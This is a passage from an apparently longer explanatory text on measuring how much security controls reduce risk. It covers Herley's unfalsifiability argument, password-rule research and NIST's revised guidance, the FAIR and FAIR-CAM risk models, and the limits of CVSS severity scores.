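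Some of what the lists asked for is probably impossible. Nobody has a credible way to give a large, changing system a single score for its security against every attacker. The researcher Cormac Herley has separately argued, on logical grounds, that no observation can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security. Narrower properties are easier to measure. The INFOSEC Research Council noted that testers can measure how often a fingerprint reader accepts the wrong person, though that figure means little if an attacker can bypass the reader.

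Measuring a control's effect across many firms is a different case, because it mainly lacked data. Nicol and colleagues observed that software engineers had decades of evidence on which practices prevent accidental faults, but "essentially none" on which prevent security flaws. Security failures are also rare. By their figures for open-source software, a million reported problems would include between 500 and 50,000 related to security, of which at most 1,000 would cause a failure in real use. At MetriCon, Butler complained that managers received plenty of data on how often attackers probed their systems but almost none on what attacks cost. The 18 studies that Woods and Seymour found, along with insurers' claims records, have started to fill this gap.

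The data were missing largely because nobody gained by supplying them. According to *Four Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing*, a firm had nothing to gain from being the first to disclose its failures, and some firms feared that disclosure would look like an admission of negligence. Executives could also no longer say that they had not known. The National Academies found that software licences usually disclaim the seller's liability and may forbid customers to assess the product's risks. Buyers who cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one will not pay more for the secure one, so sellers have little reason to make products secure or to prove that they are. Suppliers have used the difficulty of measuring security as an argument against regulation that might have changed those incentives.

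Poor incentives therefore explain much of the delay in measuring protection against ordinary crime. Governments could require firms to report losses from such crime, and insurers could reward firms that report them. Neither step would produce a useful record of attacks that have never happened or that only a few very capable attackers could carry out.

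## Password rules and the argument that security claims cannot be refuted

More data would settle many disputes about controls, but not all. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no data could refute some of the field's most common advice, such as "you must change your password regularly to be secure". Most of his examples concern passwords, which are a good test of the argument because official advice about them has since changed.

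### Necessary and sufficient

A control is sufficient for security if every system that has it is secure. It is necessary if every secure system has it. One observation can refute a claim of sufficiency. For example, the claim that random passwords of more than 40 characters are safe from guessing is wrong if an attacker guesses one.

To refute a claim that a control is necessary for security, a critic has to produce a secure system without that control. Herley argues that nobody can do this, because a secure system is one that will avoid harm in future, and a system that has run for years without trouble may still fail tomorrow. Observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the rule that a secure password needs at least eight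 characters, because somebody may guess his next week.

The argument works only for claims with no time limit. Anyone can check the claim "Someone will guess this password within a year" by waiting a year.

Changing the definition of security doesn't help much. A firm can call a system secure if it meets a list of goals, and an auditor can check whether it does. If an attacker breaks into a system that meets every goal, the firm learns that the list was incomplete and adds to it, but no event could show that a goal on the list was unnecessary.

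People can also easily mistake a sufficient measure for a necessary one, because the same evidence seems to support both. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one site from exposing the others. But Herley cites a calculation for someone with 100 accounts, each with its own password of 40 random bits (roughly eight random letters and digits). The passwords come to 4,000 bits, and remembering which belongs to which account takes about 525 more. Memorising all 4,525 bits is equivalent to memorising 1,362 digits of π. The rule is absurd only when combined with another common rule, that people should never write passwords down. A password manager solves the problem by storing the passwords, which breaks the second rule.

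### Proofs about models

If observation cannot show that a system is secure, one alternative is a mathematical proof, which has to start from assumptions about attackers. Herley distinguishes two types. The first is about what attackers cannot do, for example make more than 100 trillion guesses, and a successful attack will reveal when such an assumption is wrong. The second is about what attackers can do, for example steal a website's file of scrambled passwords. If they cannot in fact do it, no event will ever reveal the mistake, and users may go on choosing longer passwords than they need.

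Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, added that a proof describes a model, and we can learn only by observation how well the model fits a real system. Their example is SSH, a protocol for logging in to distant computers. Researchers had proved a variant of it secure, but others found an attack that worked on it. The proof did not account for the different ways real programs report errors. An attacker could recover some of the hidden message by sending small pieces of encrypted text and watching how the receiving computer responded.

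*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes a similar case involving seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. The proof covered confidentiality but did not account for timing. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that a program could work out secrets from tiny differences in how long the processor took.

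Proofs are still valuable. Herley and van Oorschot say that a proof concentrates doubt on its assumptions, so people know where to look for trouble. Böhme is more hopeful about closing the gap between model and system, and suggests using each successful attack to correct the model, then looking for the next. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) similarly compares security claims to scientific theories, which tests can refute but never prove. This process can keep improving a claim of sufficiency, but it does not produce a figure for risk reduction, because a proof that rules out one type of attack doesn't show how often attackers would have used it or what they will try instead.

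### When a control makes no visible difference

Many practitioners claim only that a control improves security, which sounds easier to test. The claim has support if people who use the control suffer less harm than similar people who don't. Herley describes three ways to defend the control even if both groups suffer equally, and each is sometimes right.

The control may be a backup, like lifeboats, which make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks.

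A control may also appear useless because attackers have an easier route for now. Reading a password over somebody's shoulder is usually more trouble than guessing it or recording keystrokes, so hiding the password on screen may seem to achieve nothing. It might begin to prevent attacks if the easier routes were closed.

The third defence is that the attack is too rare for the study to detect a difference. Let p₁ be the yearly rate of attacks without the control and p₂ the rate with it. For rare events, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

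n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

user-years in each group. If one user in a million falls victim each year and the control halves that, n is about 47 million. The study could follow 47 million people in each group for one year, or 9.4 million for five years. It would expect about 47 victims in one group and 24 in the other. At ransomware's base rate of 1%, 4,700 unprotected firms would supply as many victims. Smaller effects are much harder to detect. If the control prevented only a tenth of the one-in-a-million attacks, the study would need about 1.5 billion user-years in each group.

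If defenders can always use one of these explanations, no result counts against the control. Herley concludes that security measures can only accumulate, since a new attack is a reason to add one but no observation is a reason to remove one. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) applies this to managers, who are easy to convince that an extra control helps. Anyone who proposes removing a control must answer the claim that the remaining ones are less secure, which is impossible to refute. The waste matters most when the effort recurs, as with an unnecessary password rule, which takes effort from every user for as long as it lasts, whereas an unnecessary proof takes effort from its developers only once.

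### Stating the conditions

Herley proposes that people who recommend a control state the conditions under which it should visibly change outcomes. If those conditions hold and outcomes don't change, the claim is wrong. For lifeboats, the claim would be that when ships sink, more passengers survive on those with lifeboats. A condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague, because whenever the control seems to make no difference, its defenders can say that the attackers were not motivated enough.

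A good condition also makes the statistics easier. Suppose that the one-in-a-million attack happens in two stages. Each year criminals steal the passwords of one user in 100,000, then abuse a tenth of those accounts. To detect the effect of a control that halves the abuse, a study of all users would need 47 million user-years per group. A study of users whose passwords have already been stolen would need only about 430 accounts per group, because the control cuts their rate of abuse from 10% to 5%. Some field studies of multi-factor authentication have taken this approach. A full estimate of risk reduction also requires knowing how often passwords are stolen, which a separate study can measure.

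### What happened to password rules

Herley looked for evidence behind the usual password advice and found no organisation that supported it with evidence of improved outcomes or with testable claims. Some avoided making a claim by calling their advice "tips" or "best practices". Without measured effects, nobody could say which rules mattered most. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts in which the importance they gave to different pieces of advice for users varied greatly.

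The rule that passwords should mix letters, digits and symbols goes back to the 1970s. Morris and Thompson had noticed that people chose English words, and assumed that the rule would push them towards random strings. According to Herley and van Oorschot, hardly anyone checked this assumption for three decades. Morris and Thompson had also recommended storing passwords only in scrambled form, which protects them well but made it hard to see what people were choosing. When researchers examined large collections of real passwords, they found the rule had not had the predicted effect. NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to its current guidelines, explains that someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1!" instead, and that attackers know this.

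The rule that people should change their passwords every few months is meant to shut out an attacker who has already captured a password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested this rule more directly in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*. They obtained the scrambled password histories of 10,374 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, which made users choose a new password every three months, and cracked enough passwords to study 7,752 of the accounts. They then wrote a program that learned how people usually alter an old password, for example by changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2", and tried those alterations on accounts it had not learned from.

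Given an old password, the program found a later one for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. That assumes the attacker can test guesses on their own computer. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but the program still broke 13% of accounts within five guesses. The 7,752 accounts were probably easier to break than average, since the researchers had to leave out those whose passwords they could not crack. Even if the program had failed on every account they left out, the 41% would fall only to about 31%.

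This finding refuted the assumption that a forced change reliably shuts an attacker out. It did not show that forced changes achieve nothing, since the program failed on 59% of accounts, and on 87% when limited to five guesses. Zhang and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could guess the new password, not how many break-ins the rule prevented. They also had no comparable passwords from a system without forced changes, so they could not tell whether the rule made people choose weaker passwords in the first place.

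NIST has since reversed its advice. William Burr, who wrote the agency's 2003 password recommendations, later called them outdated and even harmful, according to G DATA's *Changing passwords regularly damages security* (2020). NIST's *Special Publication 800-63B* (2017) said organisations "SHOULD NOT" require periodic changes or mixtures of character types, which in NIST's terminology discourages a practice without forbidding it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed this to "SHALL NOT", which organisations must follow without exception to comply. They must still force a change if there is evidence that the password is compromised.

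Institutions do sometimes remove security measures, so Herley's claim that no possible observation can justify removing one is too strong as a description of what they do. His logical point still holds, because NIST did not find that accounts with forced password changes suffered as many break-ins as accounts without them. NIST explained in its FAQ that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to change them soon, and often just increase a number in the old one. Researchers had refuted an assumption about users, and the rule no longer seemed worth the trouble. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), Herley says that mistakes about passwords were to be expected but should not have taken decades to discover.

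NIST dropped the other rules but raised the minimum length for a password that is a user's only protection from eight characters to 15. Longer passwords are harder to guess, but NIST notes that many attacks, including phishing and keystroke logging, work equally well on passwords of any length. The new minimum therefore rests on an assumption about how often attackers guess passwords, and the appendix gives no count of break-ins to support it.

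Many organisations have been slow to follow the new advice. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security dropped its recommendation of regular changes in 2020. Three years later, Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues surveyed 80 people at German companies for *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (2023), and 45% said their company still forced regular changes. The researchers recruited participants through the office's newsletter, so these companies were probably better informed than most. The two main reasons people gave were that the changes increased security and that somebody, such as a business partner or an auditor, still required them. The first is the type of claim Herley complained about. The second shows that a company can keep a rule even if nobody there believes in it.

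### Rejecting a control without refuting it

The cryptographer Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called Herley's argument "both true and not true". Schneier agreed that it is easier to demand that every air passenger take off their shoes than to argue that they need not, but pointed out that people can still compare measures by estimating what each one costs and achieves.

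This is a good reply, because a measure can be a waste even if it works. If a rule completely stopped the attack that strikes one user in a million each year, but took every user four minutes a year, a million users would spend about 67,000 hours a year to spare one person. Unless the attack does extraordinary damage, the rule is not worth having, and showing this doesn't require proof that it has no effect. The calculation assumes, however, that attackers won't switch to this attack once people drop the rule. Herley answered in the comments that he would like to see much more discussion of cost-effectiveness, but that progress is hard if an appeal to "a sufficiently motivated attacker" can override the lack of any visible benefit.

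Evidence can change how likely a claim is without refuting it. One commenter on Schneier's post answered the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence with "It is if you've looked." Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that a control halves attacks and that it does nothing. A study of two groups of equal size then finds ten victims in each. These numbers are far too small to rule out a halving by the usual standard, but the result is about 3.2 times as likely if the control does nothing as it is if the control halves attacks. The manager should now put the probability that it does nothing at about 76%. Herley treats a failure to find a significant difference as if it provided no evidence either way, but it can help a manager decide how to spend a budget.

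A security claim is also easier to refute if it states the size of the effect. The claim that a control improves security could be true even if the improvement were too small to detect. But a larger study could refute the claim that the control halves account theft. If it found 100 victims in each of two matched groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 24% reduction to a 32% increase, which excludes a halving. Claims about risk reduction usually state the size of the effect. Herley's argument applies fully to a regulator who calls a control essential, but much less to a vendor who promises a 50% reduction in a named type of attack over the next year.

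All of these replies depend on counting victims. If neither group has suffered any attacks, the manager's two hypotheses remain almost equally likely. That is the case for attacks nobody has yet carried out, including many that AI developers worry about. People then have to rely on their understanding of how a control works. Another commenter on Schneier's post objected that some programming languages are guaranteed to prevent certain flaws. Herley accepted that people can prove such guarantees, but said they cannot then show that everybody needs them.

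Knowing how a control works is still good evidence that it will help against a particular attack, provided that someone has tested each step of the mechanism. They can do this without waiting for a real attack. The rule that passwords must contain digits and symbols also had a plausible mechanism, but one of its steps was a wrong guess about how people would behave.

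## FAIR and its comparison of attacker capability with resistance

An analyst who has no counts of victims can still use knowledge of attackers and defences to estimate how much a control reduces risk. The best-known way to organise that knowledge is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), devised by Jack Jones, who later co-founded the risk software company RiskLens. The Open Group, a consortium that writes technology standards, first published FAIR's list of factors as a standard in 2009. FAIR keeps the two factors of the annual loss expectancy, frequency and cost, but splits each into smaller parts. Some risk models for AI have the same structure.

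### From contacts to losses

The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, defines risk in its *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". An analyst starts with one scenario, such as criminals breaking into an online shop to steal customer records, and estimates how often it will happen.

| Factor | Meaning | Example |
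|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often attackers come within reach of the system | 20 times a year |
| Probability of action | Chance that an attacker within reach tries to do harm | 10% |
| Threat event frequency | Attempts per year (the first two rows multiplied) | 2 |
| Susceptibility | Chance that an attempt causes a loss | 20% |
| Loss event frequency | Losses per year (attempts times susceptibility) | 0.4 |

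The probability of action depends on what attackers think they could gain, how hard the attack looks and how likely they are to get caught. A camera above a cash machine can therefore reduce risk without making the machine harder to break open.

To estimate the cost of an incident, the analyst adds up the direct losses, such as lost sales and the wages of the people who repair the damage. The analyst also estimates the losses that follow if customers, regulators or investors react, such as fines and lawsuits. These losses have their own probability because many incidents provoke no reaction.

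Two of the definitions leave out real harm. According to The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, analysts should count only losses to the organisation that owns the system. If thieves use the stolen records to defraud the shop's customers, analysts count only what the shop loses when those customers sue it or stop buying from it. The Open Group also treats an unnoticed loss as only an attempt. A shop that stops checking for stolen data would therefore record fewer losses and a lower susceptibility.

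### Attackers in order of ability

An analyst with good records can calculate susceptibility by division. If a firm recorded 500 attempts last year and ten of them caused a loss, its susceptibility was 2%. For analysts without such records, FAIR compares the attacker's capability, meaning skill, time and resources, with the control's resistance:

Susceptibility = Pr(threat capability > resistance strength)

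FAIR expresses attacker capability and resistance as percentiles from 0 to 100. An attacker at the 75th percentile is more capable than 75% of all attackers, and a control with a resistance of 80 stops every attacker up to the 80th percentile.

Suppose the shop's controls have a resistance of 80 and the capability of its attackers is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Only attackers above 80 succeed, so susceptibility is 20%. If only attackers between 60 and 100 try, half of them are above 80 and susceptibility is 50%, although the controls have not changed.

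Whether the shop is worse off depends on what happened to the weaker attackers. With 100 attempts a year, a susceptibility of 20% means 20 losses. If the attackers below 60 have given up, 40 attempts remain and half succeed, which is still 20 losses. If stronger attackers have replaced them, there are still 100 attempts and 50 succeed. Susceptibility is 50% in both cases, so it can't show whether losses have risen without the number of attempts.

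The value of a better control also depends on who is attacking. Here is what happens if the shop raises its resistance from 80 to 90:

| Capability of the attackers | Susceptibility at 80 | Susceptibility at 90 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 20% | 10% | Half |
| 60 to 100 | 50% | 25% | Half |
| 90 to 100 | 100% | 100% | None |

A vendor could truthfully say that the upgrade halves successful attacks by criminals in general, even if a firm that mainly worries about foreign intelligence services would gain nothing from it.

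### Thousands of imaginary years

Analysts don't know a control's exact resistance, so they enter a lowest, a most likely and a highest value for each factor. A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from those ranges thousands of times. The attack succeeds whenever the capability drawn is higher than the resistance, such as 85 against 78. The share of draws in which the attack succeeds is the susceptibility. The computer can simulate whole years in the same way, drawing a number of attempts and a cost for each one that succeeds.

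Suppose the shop expects an average of two attempts a year, each with a 20% chance of success. Its analyst is 90% sure that a successful theft would cost between $50,000 and $5 million, and assumes that most thefts would cost fairly little and a few would cost a great deal (a log-normal distribution). The average loss is about $530,000 a year, but about 67% of the simulated years have no loss and about 12% have losses of more than $1 million. A manager can use this range of outcomes to judge whether the shop could survive a bad year, which would not be possible from a single annual loss expectancy.

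The simulation can be no more accurate than the ranges the analyst enters, and the highest value can affect the result most even though the analyst knows least about it. Many analysts use the PERT distribution, whose average is the lowest value plus four times the most likely value plus the highest value, all divided by six. If the lowest, most likely and highest costs are $10,000, $100,000 and $10 million, the average is about $1.7 million. Raising the highest cost to $20 million raises the average to about $3.4 million. Both averages come almost entirely from the guess about the worst case, and running more simulations will not improve that guess.

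*Know your cyber blind spots* (2021), by the consultancy Milliman, similarly complains that modellers run simulations on experts' guesses as if they were historical records. It adds that managers cannot tell how much each guess contributes to the result. But an analyst can show them by changing one input at a time, as with the $10 million, so this is more a criticism of careless practice than of the method. The FAIR Institute also points out that FAIR does not require PERT or expert guesses if better data exist.

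### A scale without a unit

The Open Group and the FAIR Institute both explain capability and resistance by comparing the attacker to a weight hanging from a rope and the control to the rope, which breaks if the weight exceeds its strength. Engineers can measure the weight and the rope's strength in the same unit, but The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* concedes that security controls have no scale of force as well defined as the one for ropes. The FAIR Institute's *Threat Capability and Resistance Strength* leaves analysts to decide what counts as force and how to quantify it. The Institute's 2025 reference calls capability and resistance abstract measurements.

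To place a criminal gang at the 75th percentile, an analyst would need to know how capable all the other attackers are, and nobody has a list of them. There is also no single ranking of attackers because, as The Open Group notes, a network engineer may be skilled at technical attacks but bad at accounting fraud. In practice, analysts write a profile of the likely attackers, including their motives, sponsors, skills and resources, and use judgment to turn it into a range of percentiles. The FAIR Institute's draft *Analyst's Guide to Cyber Risk Data Sources* (2025) suggests data sources for every factor, including attacker capability and resistance.

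A percentile also changes when the population of attackers changes, even if the control stays the same. Suppose 200 of the world's 1,000 attackers can beat a control, so its resistance is 80. If 1,000 beginners join them and none can beat the control, its resistance rises to 90. It now stops a larger share of attackers, but the same 200 people can still get in. If somebody then publishes a free tool that lets half of the beginners beat it, its resistance falls to 65.

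The comparison can also be circular. A resistance of 80 means that 80% of all attackers would fail against the control. If the firm's attackers are a typical mix, estimating resistance is the same as guessing the susceptibility and subtracting it from 100. Using two scales helps only when the firm faces an unusual group of attackers, because the analyst can then reason about how that group differs from attackers in general.

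The Open Group partly agrees, recommending that analysts estimate the frequency of losses directly when they have enough data on past losses. It warns that the lower factors in the tree can be more abstract and harder to estimate without improving the result. But it suggests comparing capability with resistance when an organisation is choosing between controls, because the analyst can then estimate how much each control would raise resistance. Analysts are therefore most likely to need this comparison, the least measurable part of FAIR, when asked how much a control reduces risk.

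The same standard says that comparing attacker capability with resistance should give the same susceptibility as the share of recorded attempts that succeed, so analysts can check one against the other. If an analyst's percentiles imply 20% and the firm's records show 2%, the percentiles are probably wrong, unless the firm has missed many of its losses. This check works for common attacks on existing controls. If the firm has not yet installed a control, somebody has to test it or find another firm that uses it.

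### The case for trained guesses

Like Soo Hoo, FAIR's defenders prefer explicit estimates to unstated ones. In a 2007 exchange on the TaoSecurity blog, *More Thoughts on FAIR*, one defender answered the charge that FAIR's inputs were arbitrary by asking why anyone who seriously wanted to use the method would enter arbitrary figures instead of their best guesses. The defender argued that, given those guesses and the model's assumptions, FAIR would produce the best estimate that the analyst's knowledge allowed.

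Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen developed this argument at length in their 2016 book *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*. They define a measurement as any observation that reduces uncertainty, even if a lot remains. In their view, a model only has to be better than what people would otherwise use, which is usually intuition or a rating of high, medium or low. Those are also subjective, and nobody can check them afterwards.

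They also argue that people can learn to make better guesses. Most experts start out overconfident, so the truth falls outside their "90% sure" ranges far more than 10% of the time. The Open Group's standard on risk analysis includes a training method based on Hubbard's work. The analyst begins with an absurdly wide range, for example that the wingspan of a Boeing 787 is between 10 and 300 feet, and narrows it. The analyst then imagines choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. The first wins if the true wingspan is within the range, and the second has a 90% chance of winning on the spin of a wheel. An analyst who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range until the two bets seem equally good.

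Small samples can also help. If a firm picks five past firewall faults at random, there is a 94% chance that the median duration of all its faults lies between the shortest and longest of the five. The median falls outside that range only if all five faults lasted longer than the median or all five were shorter, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%.

The case for calibrated estimates is strong when somebody can eventually look up the quantity, as with wingspans, repair times and legal bills. Analysts get feedback on those estimates and can correct themselves. They never find out whether a gang was at the 75th percentile of attacker capability, so good results on trivia questions are weak evidence that they can estimate capability. A range that reflects the analyst's uncertainty may also be too wide to help. If an analyst can only place a control's resistance between the 20th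 and 95th percentiles of attacker capability, its susceptibility to attackers in general could be anything from 5% to 80%.

Jones accepts that the results will be rough. In the Risk.net article *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says*, he urged banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy, meaning a range that contains the true value. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, argues in *FAIR* that putting risk in financial terms leads to more objective decisions, but stating a guess in dollars does not make it more reliable.

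Careful guesses also can't correct a mistake in the structure of the model. A bank risk manager quoted in another Risk.net article, *Modelling cyber risk*, said that a large bank with poor defences may suffer few attacks because criminals think it is well protected. FAIR can account for this through the probability of action. But The Open Group assumes that the factors vary independently, whereas a new control may change both how many attackers try and how capable they are. An analyst who raises the resistance and changes nothing else assumes that the control won't displace any attackers.

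### Controls that stop working

FAIR had been an open standard for more than a decade when the FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM*, written in late 2023, acknowledged that risk managers still had no defensible way to say how much risk their latest major investment had removed. The Institute's solution was an extension of FAIR, the *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), which it published as a standard in January 2025.

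FAIR-CAM sorts the functions of controls into three families. Loss event controls, such as firewalls and backups, directly affect how often losses happen or how large they are. Variance management controls, such as a weekly scan for misconfigured firewalls, keep other controls in working order. Decision support controls, such as training, risk analysis and bonuses, help people make better choices. The Institute describes an imaginary firm whose managers often forget to cancel the accounts of people who leave. The managers know the rule, understand why it matters and have an easy tool, but nobody rewards them for following it. An incentive might reduce the risk more cheaply than more security software.

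Each function has its own unit, such as a percentage of attacks blocked, hours between inspections or money saved. FAIR-CAM also specifies which functions depend on each other. To detect an intruder, a firm needs evidence, someone to look at it and the ability to recognise what it shows. If intruders use a building's four entrances equally, cameras cover only one entrance and the guard recognises half of the intruders on film, the firm detects at most an eighth of all intruders. For prevention, however, any one control can be enough to stop an attack.

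The FAIR Institute then distinguishes a control's intended efficacy, which is how well it works in good condition, from its operational efficacy, which allows for the time it spends out of order. For controls that either work perfectly or not at all, the overview gives a formula. If a control breaks down F times a year and each fault lasts D days, the chance that it is working on a given day is

(1 − F/365)^D

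This is the chance that no fault began during the last D days. A control that fails once a year for 36 days works about 91% of the time. If the firm repairs it within seven days, the figure is about 98%.

Most controls are never perfect and rarely useless. The Institute says that the formula for them is much more complex and does not give it, but a simple average over time shows the idea. Suppose a control stops 90% of attacks when it works properly and 30% when it is degraded, which happens on 80 days a year:

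(285 × 90% + 80 × 30%) / 365 ≈ 77%

23% of attacks succeed, more than twice the 10% the firm would expect from the control's intended efficacy. The 23% assumes that attacks arrive evenly through the year. If attackers notice and half of the year's attacks come during the 80 days when the control is weak, 40% succeed.

The Institute's main example is a firewall protecting a web application that would otherwise have a 10% yearly chance of a $10 million theft, an expected loss of $1 million a year. The firewall blocks every attack when it works, but it breaks down twice a year and stays broken for 45 days on average, because staff check it only every 90 days. The formula puts its working time at about 78%, which lowers the yearly chance of a theft to about 2% and the expected loss by about $800,000. Weekly checks would shorten the average fault to three and a half days and lower the chance of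 a theft to about 0.2%, saving another $200,000 a year.

This improves on comparing percentiles because a firm can measure how often its firewalls break and how long they stay broken. The FAIR Institute calls the newer approach more reliable than the classic way of deriving susceptibility, and easier to support with evidence. But the example, which the Institute offers only as an illustration, still assumes that a working firewall stops every attack. If it stops 60% of attacks, the saving falls from about $800,000 to about $470,000, and maintenance data would not show the difference. The Institute also says that a proper analysis requires special software, and companies need its permission to use FAIR-CAM commercially, so it has a stake in the method's success.

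### A simulated hospital

*Control Physiology* (2026) describes the first agent-based model of FAIR-CAM. In an agent-based model, separate software actors each follow their own rules, and this one has eight types of actor. Its controls wear out, the systems that monitor them can also fail, and repairs compete for a limited budget. The researchers simulated ransomware attacks on a hospital 1,000 times.

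The controls' average efficacy differed from the result of FAIR-CAM's formula by about 17%. The gap came from outside changes that degraded several controls at once, such as a new attack method, because controls that fail together cannot back each other up. It grew as these changes became more frequent and disappeared when controls degraded only because of the hospital's own drift.

When the repair budget fell below a threshold of between five and ten engineer-hours a month, faults piled up faster than staff could fix them, and expected losses jumped to about 2.8 times their previous level. A single broken monitoring system also let faults build up unnoticed in every control it was supposed to watch.

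The simulation shows what follows from FAIR-CAM's assumptions when controls affect one another, and it gives companies good reason to check whether their own repairs are falling behind. The 17% and 2.8 figures depend on the details of one invented hospital. The researchers compared the formula with a simulation but did not compare either with losses at a real hospital.

### Checking forecasts against losses

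The 2025 FAIR-CAM standard lists back-testing, or checking a model against past events, as one way to judge a risk model's accuracy, but it reports no back-test results. A firm could run its own test if it kept its old forecasts. Suppose it forecast a 5% yearly chance of loss for each of 50 unrelated scenarios. It would then expect two or three losses a year, but if the true chance were 10%, it should expect five. Five losses in one year would not be enough to show that the forecasts were wrong, because a firm with correct forecasts has about a 10% chance of five or more. Over five years, however, the firm should expect 12 or 13 losses if its forecasts are correct, and the chance of 25 or more would be less than one in a thousand.

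A forecast about one control is harder to test, because a single firm can go years without a theft whether or not the control works. Fifty similar firms that pooled their records would learn much more quickly. In the Institute's example, a firewall cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%. The fifty firms should expect one theft a year between them if that is right, and five if the firewall does nothing. If it does nothing, they would have only about a 3% chance of seeing fewer than two thefts in the first year. Few thefts could also mean that the original 10% was too high, so the group would need to include some firms without the firewall.

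## Vulnerability counts and severity scores

Analysts who want measured inputs for a model like FAIR often use data on software vulnerabilities, because the field counts and scores these flaws more thoroughly than anything else. Most public counts come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that gives each known flaw an identifier. A flaw in a small WordPress add-on (CVE-2023-1730) gets one entry, as does a flaw in Windows that may affect hundreds of millions of computers.

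No security team can fix every known flaw. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), cites research in which companies fixed about 16% of their flaws a month, partly because they have to test each update to make sure it breaks nothing. It also cites a study that found evidence of attacks on only 5% of published flaws. Companies would have little to worry about if the flaws they fixed always included the ones attackers exploit, so choosing the right flaws to fix matters a great deal.

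### How a flaw gets its score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual guide to severity, rates flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns the system. Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical.

The base score describes the flaw itself. Whoever scores it records how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, and whether the attacker needs an account or the help of a user. The scorer also records how much the attack damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. Wixey, a researcher at the security company Sophos, goes through the arithmetic of version 3.1 in *Prioritizing patching*. If the damage stays within the flawed component, the formula is:

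Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each scores 0.56 if the damage is high, 0.22 if low and 0 if none. The other four terms stand for the attacker's route, the attack's complexity, the privileges required and the user's involvement. The base score is the sum of the damage result and the result from the other four terms, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

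A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take full control of a machine, without an account or anyone's help, has an impact of 5.9 and an exploitability of 3.9, so it scores 9.8. If the attacker has to touch the machine, the value for the attack route falls from 0.85 to 0.2, which lowers the exploitability to 0.9 and the score to 6.8.

The second flaw, which requires physical access, scores about 70% as high as the first but probably carries far less than 70% of the risk, since billions of people can reach a machine over the internet and perhaps a few dozen can touch it. CVSS adds ease of attack to damage instead of multiplying them, so a flaw that almost nobody can exploit still gets all its points for damage.

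FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the base score measures severity, not risk, because it ignores both the attackers and the place where the software runs. NIST, which publishes base scores in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), also warns in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* that the score does not measure risk. The score describes a reasonable worst case. It assumes that attackers have a working exploit, although only 3% to 5% of flaws on the CVE list have known exploits, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*.

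Each organisation is supposed to adjust the score for current threats and its own defences. In one of FIRST's examples, a flaw in a network device starts at 9.3. Putting the device behind a firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and adding a system that recognises and blocks the attack lowers it to 7.7. If the device is also switched on only some of the time, the score stays at 7.7.

These adjustments are the closest CVSS comes to measuring what a control does. But a drop from 9.3 to 7.7 doesn't correspond to any particular reduction in successful attacks. The score would be the same whether the blocking system stopped half of them or 99%.

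### Rankings treated as quantities

In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues criticised the CVSS formula for treating rankings as quantities without justifying the numbers. The formula assigns 0.56 to high damage and 0.22 to low damage, which makes high damage about two and a half times as bad, although the ranking only establishes that it is worse. Other numbers that preserve the same rankings could put the vulnerabilities in a different order of severity.

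An earlier version of the CVSS formula gave many flaws the same few scores, so FIRST's working group chose new numbers partly to get "a better spread", according to its *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History*. Spreading the scores out helps a team sort a long list, but it doesn't show that the order is right.

Version 4.0, released in 2023, addresses part of this criticism. FIRST grouped about 15 million possible combinations of characteristics into 270 sets and asked experts which of two sets was more severe. It then ranked the sets with Elo, which ranks chess players by who beats whom. Five members of the working group marked where they thought low, medium, high and critical should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers. The ranking no longer depends on multiplying invented numbers, but it still represents expert opinion about severity, and none of these steps used records of attacks or losses.

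The formula also helps only if scorers agree on a flaw's characteristics. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) tested this on common types of flaw and found that CVSS users often disagreed.

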